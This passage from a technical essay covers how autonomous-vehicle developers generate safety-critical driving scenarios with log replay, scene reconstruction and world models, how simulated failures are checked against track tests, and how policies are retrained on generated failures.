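Log replay starts a simulation from a recording of real operation. The simplest edit to the van recording is to delay the braking. If the car brakes half a second later, it travels another 6 metres first, which leaves only 8.4 metres for braking, and it hits the van at about 6.6 metres per second. Any delay of more than 0.2 seconds causes a collision.

This edit is well supported because the speed, the distance and the braking all come from the recording. Beyond the recording, it assumes only that the van driver would have done the same thing. That is reasonable over half a second, because people take longer than that to notice a danger and respond, but not over five seconds, since the van driver might see the car coming and pull forward. Rahmani and colleagues list "counterfactual validity under intervention" among the requirements for traffic simulation, meaning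 that the simulated traffic should still behave correctly after someone changes the scene.

Larger edits give another vehicle a new path. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, at the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz, do this in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026). They choose the vehicle's acceleration and steering angle at each time step, so a car could always drive the path. They search for attacks, which are paths that bring the vehicle into conflict with a particular driving system. They then discard any attack that leaves no escape path with at least 4 metres of clearance after a one-second reaction delay. This removed 15% of the attacks as unavoidable.

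A video model turns the surviving scenes into camera images, which takes about 1.4 GPU-hours for a 5.4-second clip from six cameras. Seyam and colleagues calculate that rendering every candidate for 50 scenes would take roughly 4,300 GPU-hours, so their search uses exact object positions instead of camera images. The search takes 30 hours, plus 70 for rendering. This method assumes that the driving system perceives the other vehicle correctly. One of the two systems they tested had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of collisions on an existing benchmark, so the assumption seems fair for that system. But the search will not find crashes that begin with a missed detection.

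### Rebuilding the scene so that it can be seen from elsewhere

If the car brakes late, its cameras travel 2.4 metres beyond the point where the recorded car stopped, and no recorded image shows the view from there. Neural scene reconstruction can produce the missing view. Most recent systems use 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a very large number of soft, coloured blobs. Software adjusts the blobs until images rendered from the recorded camera positions match the recorded frames, and can then render the view from a new position. Developers can check the rendering by leaving some frames out of the reconstruction and comparing them with images rendered from the same positions. The result is probably good for a camera 2.4 metres further along the same lane.

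Moving the other vehicles is harder, because the recording may show only one side of them. Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang addressed this problem in *CriticalScenes* (2026), which turns ordinary drives into collision courses. They reconstructed 53 recorded scenes, storing each vehicle separately from the background, and sent a vehicle from the scene towards the recording car. They tracked which of eight directions the cameras had seen each vehicle from, and avoided scenes that would show a side the cameras had not seen enough of. A generative model then repaired holes and distortions in the images, so parts of what the driving system sees are generated rather than reconstructed.

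Out of 1,060 attempts, 979 produced a feasible path. Theocharous and colleagues selected 259 for variety, and 188 passed the final checks, which still included visual inspection by a person. In a sample of 20 scenes, two driving systems detected the inserted vehicle in 99.5% and 98.0% of unobstructed views at 5 to 15 metres, but in 71.8% and 65.0% at 25 to 35 metres.

These detection rates are weaker evidence of realism than they look, because one of the checks required a detector to find the inserted vehicle and so had already removed the scenes with the worst images. That check could also remove a realistic scene in which a real car would have been hard to see.

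Generated scenes still lack some important details. *World Engine*, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), is among the most developed systems of this type. According to *Making the World React Realistically* (2026), it fills in the unseen sides of vehicles and makes the surrounding traffic react to the car. But the later paper also reports that existing methods do not generate realistic vehicle signal lights. A simulator with this weakness would be poorly suited to finding Waymo's school-bus failures, which depended on flashing lights and an extended stop arm.

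### Where the evidence runs out

Suppose a developer now adds a pedestrian who steps out from behind the van. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a framework that makes this kind of addition, placing new road users in reconstructed scenes to create situations missing from the recordings. The pedestrian's timing, walking speed and reaction are not measured, unlike the street, the van and the car's initial speed.

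The developer can take each of these from recordings of other pedestrians, so each is plausible on its own. But no recording shows whether a person at this spot would freeze, run or step back when a car brakes late for the van, so the recordings don't show that the event as a whole is realistic. The images may still be excellent, which makes the problem easy to overlook.

The third change is rain, which affects both the images and the physics. On a slippery road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, a car can't brake harder than 0.4 × 9.8, or about 3.9 metres per second squared. Even without the delay, the car would hit the van at about 5.6 metres per second. If the developer changes only the images, the simulated car will still brake as if the road were dry, and the simulation will wrongly show it stopping safely.

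In practice, companies seem to stay fairly close to their recordings. In *World Modeling for Physical AI*, the researcher kashyap7x writes that deployed work looks more like reconstructing recorded surroundings and altering the traffic than open-ended generation.

### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D environments and learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce the sensor data its cars use, both camera images and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Ordinary video contains no lidar, so the model has to learn from Waymo's own data what lidar would record in a given scene.

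Engineers can control the result in three ways. They can specify the car's driving actions, for instance to see what would have happened had it gone ahead instead of yielding. They can change the scene layout, including the road, the traffic signals and what other road users do. Or they can write a text prompt that changes the time of day, adds fog or describes an entirely invented scene. In the van example, engineers would specify the delayed braking as a driving action, add the pedestrian by changing the layout and add the rain with a text prompt.

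Waymo's demonstrations include a vehicle driving the wrong way, a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant. In others, the system converts ordinary dashcam video into camera and lidar data, and follows a new route. Waymo says Gaussian reconstructions break down on that route because too few views were recorded. A more efficient version runs longer scenes. The demonstrations show that the system can generate these scenes and that they look convincing.

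They do not establish how accurate the scenes are. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The announcement gives no figures for the error in the generated lidar distances, how often the scene departs from the requested driving action, or how often the driving software behaves the same way in a generated scene as in the matching real one. It also does not explain how a change of weather affects tyre grip. Waymo may well have measured all of this internally. The school-bus failures behind its 2025 recall arose in an everyday situation, so accuracy in common scenes matters at least as much as the ability to generate rare ones, such as an encounter with an elephant.

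Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* succeeds Genie 3. Popular AI reports in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (2026) that Google acknowledges objects and visual details in it can drift over time. In a driving test, a parked van that changes shape or position while out of view could cause a false alarm or hide a real failure.

### Generating a pedestrian collision backwards

Academic systems are smaller, but their results are public. *SAFEGEN*, by Liu, Jing and colleagues (2026), turns an ordinary driving clip into a dangerous one by creating the last frame first. A vision-language model, which handles images and text together, picks a frame where danger is plausible and describes a pedestrian who could cause it. An image model draws the pedestrian, and the software places them on the ground where the time to collision would be shortest. A video model then fills in the frames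 between the original first frame and the new last one.

Liu and colleagues had to fix the ending in advance because when they gave the video model a first frame with the pedestrian already in it and let it continue freely, many of the videos ended without a collision. The drawback is that the pedestrian moves in whatever way leads to the crash, unconstrained by any model of how pedestrians behave.

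Thirty licensed drivers sat in front of a wide surround display and watched 10 dangerous scenes mixed in with 40 ordinary ones. They rated SAFEGEN's scenes as more realistic and more threatening than those of an earlier method, ScenGE, whose pedestrians tended to move stiffly. However, the drivers did not compare the generated scenes with real videos of similar events.

The failure-discovery test used three driving models that answer questions about visual input. Another model scored how badly their answers missed the danger, on a scale where 10 is worst. SAFEGEN raised this score by an average of 24.25% over the four earlier methods. The gains over the best earlier method for each driving model were smaller: from 7.59 to 9.03, from 7.41 to 7.96 and from 9.32 to 9.61. The test was not closed-loop, so it did not show whether a car would have crashed.

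In many of the 850 scenes, avoiding the collision also requires a deceleration of 15 to 20 metres per second squared, about twice what ordinary cars can manage on a dry road. Braking could not have prevented these crashes unless the danger was visible earlier in the clip.

### Errors in motion and in response to actions

Two recent studies measured errors in world models. In *VehDyn* (2026), Wang, Du and colleagues tested whether 12 video models generate physically accurate car motion. They combined the CARLA driving simulator with a detailed model of tyres and suspension to produce reference videos of different vehicles, speeds, manoeuvres and road surfaces. They trained 11 of the models further on these videos, generated matching videos with all 12, and reconstructed the car's motion from the generated videos.

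One test checks whether the acceleration stays within the limit that friction sets:

√(aₓ² + a_y²) ≤ μg,

where aₓ and a_y are the forward and sideways accelerations, μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The reference videos met this limit in 90% of frames, the shortfall coming presumably from errors in recovering the motion. The generated videos met it in 39% to 74%. A second set of tests changed one condition, such as speed or friction, and checked whether the motion changed as it should. On the combined score for both sets, no model reached 92% of the reference score.

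Visual quality was a poor predictor of physical accuracy. DrivingWorld ranked first for dynamics but ninth for visual quality, and the model that ranked first for visual quality ranked eighth for dynamics. The study used a simulation of a single car without traffic as its reference, so it measured agreement with a good vehicle model and did not test the models against real roads.

The other study, *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), used 100 dashcam recordings of real crashes. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison gave two driving world models, Vista and GEM, a frame from half a second before each annotated impact and the path the recording car then followed. Vista generated the collision in 9% of cases and GEM in 12%. The most common failure was that the generated car left the given path, for example by slowing down. In other videos, the gap between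 the vehicles stopped closing or the other vehicle vanished.

The researchers blame the training data, in which nearly every dangerous moment ends safely. Their own model, trained on a mixture of routine driving and real accident videos, generated the collision in 86% of cases. Part of the gap may also exist because this model had learned from other dashcam clips in the same collection, with paths estimated in the same way. Training a version on that footage with the crashes removed would show how much the crashes contributed.

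The improved model also generated collisions in 8% of 50 similar clips where none occurred, compared with 2% for the other two. Even a low false rate matters when real collisions are rare. If one clip in 10,000 is about to end in a crash, then at these rates the improved model would generate more than 900 false collisions for every true one. On routine recordings from another dataset, the false rate was at most 1%, but a 1% rate would still mean about 100 false collisions for every true one.

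A world model that avoids generating collisions is the more dangerous kind for a tester, because it makes a bad action look safe. *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, calls a related tendency "optimism bias" and tests for it by altering a successful sequence of actions so that it should fail under the true dynamics.

### Checking an event that nobody recorded

World models are most attractive for events that no fleet has recorded, but without a recording there is nothing to compare the output with. Waymo, for example, can compare a generated elephant with lidar data from a real one only if a car has encountered an elephant, and then the generated version would be less needed. Ratings of how real a scene looks don't replace this comparison, as the *VehDyn* rankings show.

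The usual defence is that a world model can learn from other video what driving logs don't show. Waymo's cars may never have encountered an elephant, but the internet has plenty of videos of elephants, and a model trained on them has a reasonable basis for depicting how an elephant looks and walks. *HelloWorld* (2026) similarly argues that general video covers a much broader range of appearance, motion and interaction than annotated driving data, although such video lacks the geometric information that a driving simulator needs.

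This defence is fairly strong for appearance but weaker for lidar, which general video doesn't contain, and for the physics of a crash. The general video models in *VehDyn* did not match the best driving model on dynamics even after further training, and SAFEGEN's video model often generated scenes without the collision when it was unguided. Genie 3 may be much better than these models, but Waymo has published nothing that would show whether it is.

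A fleet operator could directly test whether general video supplies the relevant knowledge by hiding recorded events from the model. Suppose Waymo has 200 recordings of furniture falling off vehicles. It could remove them from the driving data and train two world models on the rest, with only the first pretrained on general video. Each model would then generate the rest of every hidden recording from its first second and the car's actual driving actions. If general video helps, the first model's lidar distances and object movements should be clearly closer to the recordings than the second's, and the driving software should more often respond to its scenes as it did in reality.

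*M4World* (2026) adapted a world model using a few clips of a rare type of truck that carries trees, then generated more clips. Adding these to the training data helped a detector find such trucks. This doesn't show that a world model can generate a rare object it has never seen, because the model had already seen the truck. It also doesn't show that the generated trucks move correctly, because images can help train a detector even if the motion is wrong.

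Staged events offer another check. The Wisconsin researchers drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart in six trials not used in training. They used the world models to choose between driving on and braking. Once the dummy was crossing, their own model led to braking at all 30 decision points, and Vista at 30% of them. For robots, World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) shows the same sequence of actions packing a box in simulation and in reality, so readers can compare the movements as well as the result.

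Both kinds of test mostly cover events that are common enough to record or safe enough to stage. If a model did well on 20 hidden kinds of event, engineers would have more reason to trust its simulated tornado, but the tornado would still be an extrapolation. They could test parts of it separately, such as how thick dust affects lidar or how a strong gust moves the car, but they would still have no measurement of how drivers behave when both happen at once.

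## Measuring whether simulated failures happen in reality

Engineers with thousands of simulated crashes need to know which would also happen to the real car. The most direct check is a paired test, in which they run the same situation in simulation and in reality and compare whether the car passes or fails in each. These pairs are expensive to collect, and the results are easy to misread.

### Counting false alarms and false confidence

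Suppose testers run 100 scenarios in a simulator and then stage all 100 on a track, with these invented results:

| | Real car fails | Real car passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 12 | 8 (false alarms) | 20 |
| Passes in simulation | 4 (false confidence) | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The verdicts agree in 88 tests. That sounds impressive, but a useless simulator in which the car always passes would agree in 84.

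Eight of the 20 simulated failures (40%) are false alarms, which engineers would waste time investigating. The four cases of false confidence are 5% of the 80 simulated passes, which is the figure to use when deciding how far to trust a single pass. The simulator therefore misses four of the 16 real failures (25%). With so few real failures, the 95% interval for that share runs from 7% to 52%.

If developers count every simulated run with less than a metre to spare as a failure, they will get less false confidence but more false alarms. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest such stricter criteria where false confidence is the more harmful error, provided developers also report the extra false alarms.

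A simulated run and a real run of the same scenario can disagree by chance. If a scenario ends in failure half the time, both in the simulator and on the track, the simulator has the failure rate exactly right, yet a single pair of runs will disagree half the time (2 × 0.5 × 0.5). Testers should therefore run each scenario several times in both settings and compare the failure rates. The simulator runs need repeating because their results can vary too. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) notes that more realistic simulators are harder to make deterministic.

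### Re-running simulated scenarios on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, filled in all four cells of such a table using a real Lincoln car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. In the scenario they chose, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian steps out, hesitates partway across and then walks on. Their program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping and how long the hesitation lasted. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

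Fremont and colleagues simulated 1,294 cases, and about 2% were unsafe. They picked seven of the 1,294 cases and staged them at a test site in California, using a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Comfortably safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Of the track runs based on simulated failures, 62.5% were unsafe, including one collision with the dummy. Of those based on simulated passes, 93.3% were safe. The one exception was a very near miss, in which the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. There were only eight runs based on simulated failures, so even if they were independent, the 95% interval for the 62.5% figure would run from 24% to 91%. They may not be independent, because all eight came from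 just two cases.

The simulator could have missed many real failures despite the 93.3%, because the 1,294 simulated cases included about 1,268 passes and only 26 failures. If five-eighths of the failures and one-fifteenth of the passes were unsafe on the track, the simulator would have found 16 real failures and missed 85. This estimate is almost certainly too pessimistic, because the one unsafe run came from a borderline case and the track tests probably overrepresented such cases. If 100 of the passes were borderline, a tenth of those were unsafe and all the other passes were safe, the simulator would have missed only 10. But five safe runs are far too few to show that all the non-borderline passes were safe. The experiment is good evidence that simulation helps testers choose track tests that reveal failures, but the share of real failures that the simulator misses remains almost unknown.

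A test can also have the same outcome in simulation and in reality for different reasons. When Fremont and colleagues replayed the track data, they found that Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second before the collision. In four other unsafe runs, it had wavered between giving way and going first, and in one it had wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. If a simulated car fails because it wavers and the real one fails because it doesn't detect the pedestrian, the agreement is partly luck, and a fix that works in simulation might not prevent the real failure.

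Part of the difference between simulation and track arose because a person started the dummy by hand, so its timing never quite matched the plan. To allow for this, the researchers took the actual timing from four track runs and simulated each run five more times. They compared trajectories using an average separation that combines differences in position and time. The track runs differed from their re-simulations by 0.9 to 1.4 on this measure, while the re-simulations differed from each other by only 0.2 to 0.4. Chance and the dummy's timing therefore don't explain the whole gap. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope badly.

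### Finding the source of a disagreement

To fix a simulator, engineers need to know which part of it is wrong. The gap between simulation and reality can come from five sources, each with its own symptom and test.

| Source | Typical symptom | Diagnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The same commands move the real car differently | Replay identical steering, throttle and brake commands in both settings |
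| Sensing | The software misses or misplaces an object in only one setting | Compare detections from matching positions, or give the planner exact object positions in both settings |
| Behaviour of others | Simulated people yield, freeze or crash when real ones would not | Compare their reactions and crash rates with recorded traffic |
| Coverage of situations | The real car fails in a situation that the simulator never produced | Check whether the scenario generator can produce real failures that its developers had not seen |
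| Definition of success | The recorded verdict contradicts the video | Apply the same checking program to both sets of logs, and vary its thresholds |

Errors in a test's coverage or its definition of success would remain even if the simulator were perfect, because both are part of the test rather than the simulated world.

Replaying commands can reveal errors in the simulated dynamics that driving software might otherwise hide by constantly correcting the car's path. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, sent the same steering commands to a small robot car and its simulated copy. The simulated car had an average turning radius of 0.98 metres in both directions, while the real one needed 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 metres to the left. The researchers suspect that the simulator's settings were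 based on right turns.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the stricter checks on the simulated behaviour of other drivers. Its simulated human traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's crash records, and its mix of crash types was close to Ann Arbor's. This is a good match on the events that matter most, but it only covers human drivers interacting with each other. In the same simulation, the driving system Autoware crashed about 1,000 times as often as the average human driver, and crash records can't confirm how people would react to a car that drives so badly.

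The Michigan study also illustrates the coverage problem. One part tested 14 driving skills, chosen to cover crash types that make up 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county, so more than a third of crashes were of other types. The whole study was also limited to daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather, and better physics would not have filled either gap.

Errors in the definition of success can look just like errors in the simulator. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes a search through 11,160 simulated drone tests that found 11 kinds of failure. Three of them came from mistakes in the checking program, which did not account for the autopilot treating certain commands as another flight mode.

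The 2.5-metre rule in the track experiment is a subtler case because it uses distance from the car's centre, which is 2.1 metres from the front bumper but only 0.95 metres from the side. A pedestrian 2.4 metres from the centre could be 0.3 metres from the bumper or 1.45 metres from the door. If the limit had been 2.2 metres, one of the two simulated failures would have been a pass, and only one of the other's four track runs would still have been unsafe. The run in which the car hit the dummy would have counted as false confidence. The share of reproduced failures would have fallen from five in eight to one in four, with no change to the simulator or the car.

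### One small car in four settings

The robot-car experiment also tested complete driving systems in four settings, each less simulated than the one before. In software simulation, everything is virtual. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real vehicle moves but its driving software receives simulated sensor data. Mixed reality adds virtual objects to the real vehicle's sensor data, and the fourth setting is fully real.

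Cameras around the room tracked the real car's position 100 times a second. The simulator placed its virtual car at the same spot and computed what the sensors would record there. In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the driving software received all of this simulated sensor data. In mixed reality tests, the simulator drew only the virtual objects, and the researchers' program pasted them over the real camera image. For the depth sensor, the program compared the real and virtual distances at each pixel and kept the shorter one. The driving software's commands then moved the real car, and the cycle repeated.

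Research groups use these terms differently. The Michigan track tests described earlier were called mixed reality, but because they bypassed the car's sensors, they were closer to vehicle-in-the-loop testing as defined here.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco tested two driving systems. One was a neural network, trained on 50 real laps in the first room, that steered directly from camera images. The other used a depth sensor to locate obstacles and planned a path around them. In the easy scenario, two obstacles stood on straight stretches of track. In the hard one, one obstacle stood on a bend and another just after it. The last scenario took place in a second room, with a different track and a more cluttered background. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

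| Driving system | Scenario | Software simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network | Easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network | Hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network | New room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor and planner | Easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor and planner | Hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
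| Depth sensor and planner | New room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

For the camera network, software simulation gave false alarms in the first room and false confidence in the second. Stricter pass criteria could not have fixed both. For the system with the depth sensor, simulation gave false confidence in the hard scenario, showing no failures in eight runs while the real car failed four times.

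The researchers traced those four failures to sensing by repeating the hard scenario while giving the planner exact obstacle positions. The real and simulated cars then each completed all eight runs, and the average distance between their paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The large error in the turning radius remained, but it did not change any pass or fail result in this test, presumably because the controller corrected the steering as the car drove.

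Mixed reality matched the fully real failure count in every row, which is encouraging but partly follows from how the method works. In the new room, the camera network probably failed because the surroundings were unfamiliar, and the real camera captures those same surroundings in mixed reality. The hard scenario with the depth sensor is a tougher test, but eight runs can't reliably distinguish a failure rate of 2 in 8 from one of 4 in 8. The collision locations are better evidence. In mixed reality, the car hit the same obstacle as in the fully real tests, while in the vehicle-in-the-loop tests it hit a different one.

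The main practical advantage of mixed reality is that hitting a virtual obstacle does no damage, but the obstacle has to appear in the right place. To check this, the researchers compared the outlines of virtual and real obstacles, on a scale where 1 is perfect overlap. The score was 0.90 for a single obstacle 1.2 metres ahead, but only 0.29 for two obstacles side by side at 1.6 metres.

These tests all took place indoors, with a small car moving at roughly 0.6 metres per second around stationary obstacles. The driving software ran on a workstation in every setting, so the tests did not cover delays in an onboard computer. They also did not cover how other road users react, or tyre grip and suspension at road speeds. The tests included only six combinations of system and scenario, and repeating a run on the same layout does not add a new situation. The researchers expect similar problems,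 though of a different size, with full-size cars and industrial simulators. They acknowledge that their simulator's unrealistic images may have widened the gap between simulation and reality.

### Fidelity for a particular claim

An image-similarity score can't predict whether a simulated test will give the same verdict as a real one, because the verdict also depends on how close the car is to failing and on how its software uses the image. In the robot-car experiment, the mixed-reality images scored 0.93 on a standard measure of structural similarity to the real camera images, where 1 means identical, and the fully simulated images with obstacles scored 0.21. Mixed reality also gave better verdicts. But with the same simulator and the same simulated room, the verdict on the camera network was right in the easy scenario and wrong in the hard one.

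Errors outside the image can matter just as much. In the earlier example of the van that pulls out, the real car stops 2.4 metres short. Suppose a simulator leaves out a tenth of a second of braking delay, which adds 1.2 metres to the stopping distance at that speed. The simulated car then stops 3.6 metres short, so the simulator still correctly predicts no collision. If the van pulls out 3 metres closer, the real car hits it but the simulated car stops 0.6 metres short. The timing error is the same in both cases and wouldn't show up in even the most realistic images.

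How faithful a simulator must be therefore depends on the claim it is used to support. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, said that a simulator can be adequate for testing planning but unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing. One also noted that a neural network may behave differently after engineers compress it to fit a vehicle's computer. A simulation that runs the original network would not reveal this difference, even if it modelled the street accurately.

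How closely simulated failures must match reality also depends on the purpose of the test. An engineer looking for bugs can tolerate many false alarms if they are easy to check. A simulator used to choose between two software versions only needs to rank them correctly, so an error that affects both equally may do no harm. To estimate a failure rate, the simulator must also produce each situation with the right frequency, and even a small error in the tail of the disturbance model can make the estimate badly wrong.

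Published studies mostly don't connect simulator errors to test verdicts. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped, 179 try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, and the other 56 only measure it. They sort technical measurements into four main families: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies report metrics from at least two families, nine from at least three, and three from all four. While 107 studies compare sensor data or perception, only 34 report safety outcomes such as collision rates, and only eight report how often the system passed or had to be disengaged.

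Even a study with metrics from several families may not show that one error caused another. If a simulator produces blurry images and too many crashes, the crashes could come from its model of the brakes. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine from their data how many studies trace an error through the car's behaviour to a changed verdict, so their mapping does not establish which errors matter most. The mapping also covers only peer-reviewed work from 2018 onwards, and companies may have much better comparisons that they have not published. Studies could test for causation by changing one component, holding the rest fixed and checking whether the verdict changes, as in the robot-car test with exact obstacle positions.

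### Why failures are the hardest cases to check

Real pairs are scarce partly because they take a lot of work to collect. In the pedestrian experiment, about eight people spent half a day setting up the track and another half-day on around 25 runs. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 simulated passes would fail in reality, developers would need about 3,000 real runs without a failure, by the rule of three. At 25 runs a day, that would take the same team 120 days. Real failures are even scarcer, and each one puts equipment or people at risk.

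The drone study found eight kinds of genuine failure in simulation. The researchers tried six of them with a real drone, and four recurred. The two that did not recur both involved the geofence, a virtual boundary that triggers a warning or an automatic response when the drone crosses it. The simulator evidently modelled the geofence badly. During one of the four confirmed failures, the pilot had to take over to prevent a crash. The researchers left out a seventh kind because they could not control the GPS conditions, and an eighth because the flight could have ended in a crash. When testers exclude flights for safety, the remaining pairs of simulated and real flights tend to under-represent the worst failures.

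Making a test safer can change its result. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes two generated scenarios that researchers staged on a closed road, 15 times each, with safety measures such as a limit on the vehicle's speed. Cutting a car's speed by a third more than halves its braking distance, so a pass at the lower speed would not have shown that the simulated failure was false. The car reacted too late to a pedestrian in 11 of the 15 runs of one scenario and failed to change course for a scooter in 9 of the 15 runs of the other. These results are more convincing evidence of a real weakness because the car failed so often even at reduced speed.

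However, those 30 runs cannot reveal false confidence, because the researchers re-ran only scenarios that the simulator had marked as challenging. In the invented set of 100 pairs, re-running only the 20 simulated failures would confirm 12 and find none of the four that the simulator missed. The result would still be 12 out of 20 if the simulator had missed 40. Re-runs can therefore confirm a large share of a simulator's predicted failures even when it misses most of the real ones.

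To measure false confidence, testers also have to re-run some simulated passes in reality. Most of those runs will be uneventful, so it makes sense to choose many from the cases the simulated car only just passed. Testers also need some chosen at random from the comfortable passes, in case the simulator is badly wrong about something nobody suspects, such as whether the sensors will detect a certain kind of object. If they record the probability of choosing each case, they can weight the results to estimate the overall share of false passes. Paired-data estimators can combine these results with a much larger number of simulations.

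Testers can also start from failures that have already happened. Waymo, for example, could rebuild its recorded school-bus violations in a simulator, run the faulty 2025 software through them and count how often the simulated car moves off too early. This would estimate the share of known failures that the simulator misses, without endangering anyone. The engineers would have to settle the details of each reconstruction before seeing the result, because if they kept adjusting the bus's position or the lighting until the car failed, the simulator would appear to reproduce every failure.

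Pairs also go out of date. A new planning network may bring the car into different situations or react differently to the same sensor error, so engineers have to rerun at least some of the verdict pairs. They can keep their replay results for the dynamics, because the new network doesn't change how the car responds to a given steering command.

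## Training on generated failures

Once engineers know which simulated failures are likely to be real, they can train the policy on them. They choose failures that the car could have avoided, supply a correct response to each, mix these examples with ordinary driving data and retrain. They should then test the new policy on types of failure that the generator never produced.

### Choosing and labelling the failures

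An unavoidable crash has no correct response to learn. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) therefore discards generated scenes in which the car would crash whatever it did. It also discards scenes that are physically impossible or in which the surrounding traffic breaks the rules. Taken literally, this last filter seems too strict, since a careful driver can often avoid somebody who runs a red light. A simpler check is to let an expert program drive the same scene. If the expert avoids the crash, the failure was avoidable, and the expert's path can serve as the label.

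The expert shouldn't act on information the car lacks. Suppose it is given the position of a pedestrian behind a parked van, and it brakes hard two seconds before the pedestrian appears. The camera images at that moment would look the same with nobody there, so the policy may learn to brake hard for vans. The expert in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* slows down before any parked vehicle placed to hide a pedestrian, but brakes for the pedestrian only after the pedestrian has come into view and a reaction delay has passed.

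### How the mixture inflates the danger

Because of the curse of rarity, developers make dangerous scenes far more common in training than on the road. Suppose a pedestrian runs out from between parked vehicles in one of every 100,000 real scenes, but in 10% of training scenes. That is 10,000 times the real rate. Suppose also that a visible cue, such as feet beneath a van, appears in half the dangerous scenes and 0.5% of the ordinary ones.

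| | Dangerous scenes with the cue | Ordinary scenes with the cue | Probability of danger, given the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million real scenes | 5 | 5,000 | 0.1% |
| One million training scenes | 50,000 | 4,500 | 92% |

A network that fits the training data perfectly will estimate a 92% chance of danger when the true chance is 0.1%. If the car brakes hard whenever the estimate is above 50%, the cue will trigger about 1,000 needless stops for every justified one. Needless stops are risky because the car behind may not stop in time.

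Some exaggeration is useful, though. A policy trained at the real frequency would brake only when a collision was more likely than not, which is much too late. The mixture multiplies the odds of danger by

(0.1/0.9) / (0.00001/0.99999) ≈ 11,111.

This has the same effect as treating a missed pedestrian as 11,111 times as bad as a needless hard stop. If the developers think the ratio should be 500, they can multiply the training loss on each dangerous sample by 500/11,111, or 0.045. The 50,000 dangerous scenes with the cue then count as 2,250, the network's output falls to 33%, and the car no longer brakes hard for the cue alone. A weight of 1/11,111 would restore the real frequency. Even then, the network would learn from 100,000 different dangerous scenes per million instead of ten, so the training signal would be less noisy.

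Calibration corrects the output after training instead. An output of 92% means odds of about 11 to 1, and dividing those odds by 11,111 gives a probability of about 0.1%. This only works if the policy outputs a probability, but many planners output a path.

Both corrections assume that generated dangers differ from real ones only in frequency. If the generated dangers all share a rendering flaw, the network may learn that the flaw means danger and then miss real pedestrians. Developers can reduce this risk by also rendering ordinary scenes with the same software.

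### Paired scenes without the pedestrian

The flywheel study shows how much those ordinary scenes matter. For every scene with a hidden pedestrian, the researchers generated a control with the same street and parked vehicle but no pedestrian. They trained the policy on both kinds of scene mixed with real driving, then measured how often it failed at four levels of difficulty, defined by the time to collision when the pedestrian appears. They divided the next round of dangerous scenes among the levels in proportion to the failure rates. If a policy failed in 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of cases at the four levels, the next 400 dangerous scenes would be split 160, 120, 80 and 40.

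After five rounds, the share of test scenes without a predicted collision rose from 39% to 76.5% for the driving model ReCogDrive and from 26% to 58% for another model, AutoVLA. Needless braking in the controls never exceeded 1.3%. When the researchers left the controls out of training, the collision-free rate rose to 94.4%, but only because the policy braked indiscriminately, so a developer who counted collisions alone would have picked that policy.

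These figures come from plans that the models made at fixed moments, so a bad plan did not affect what the model saw next. The tests used new streets but the same type of danger as the training. The researchers also put ReCogDrive in a full-size car, where safe passes rose from one of five runs to four of five. With so few runs, a gain at least that large would occur about 10% of the time even if the training had no effect.

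Both models mainly learned to slow down before reaching the parked vehicle. They still braked weakly after the pedestrian appeared. Slowing early is sensible when a van blocks the view, but it probably wouldn't help with someone who steps off an open pavement.

### SimScale

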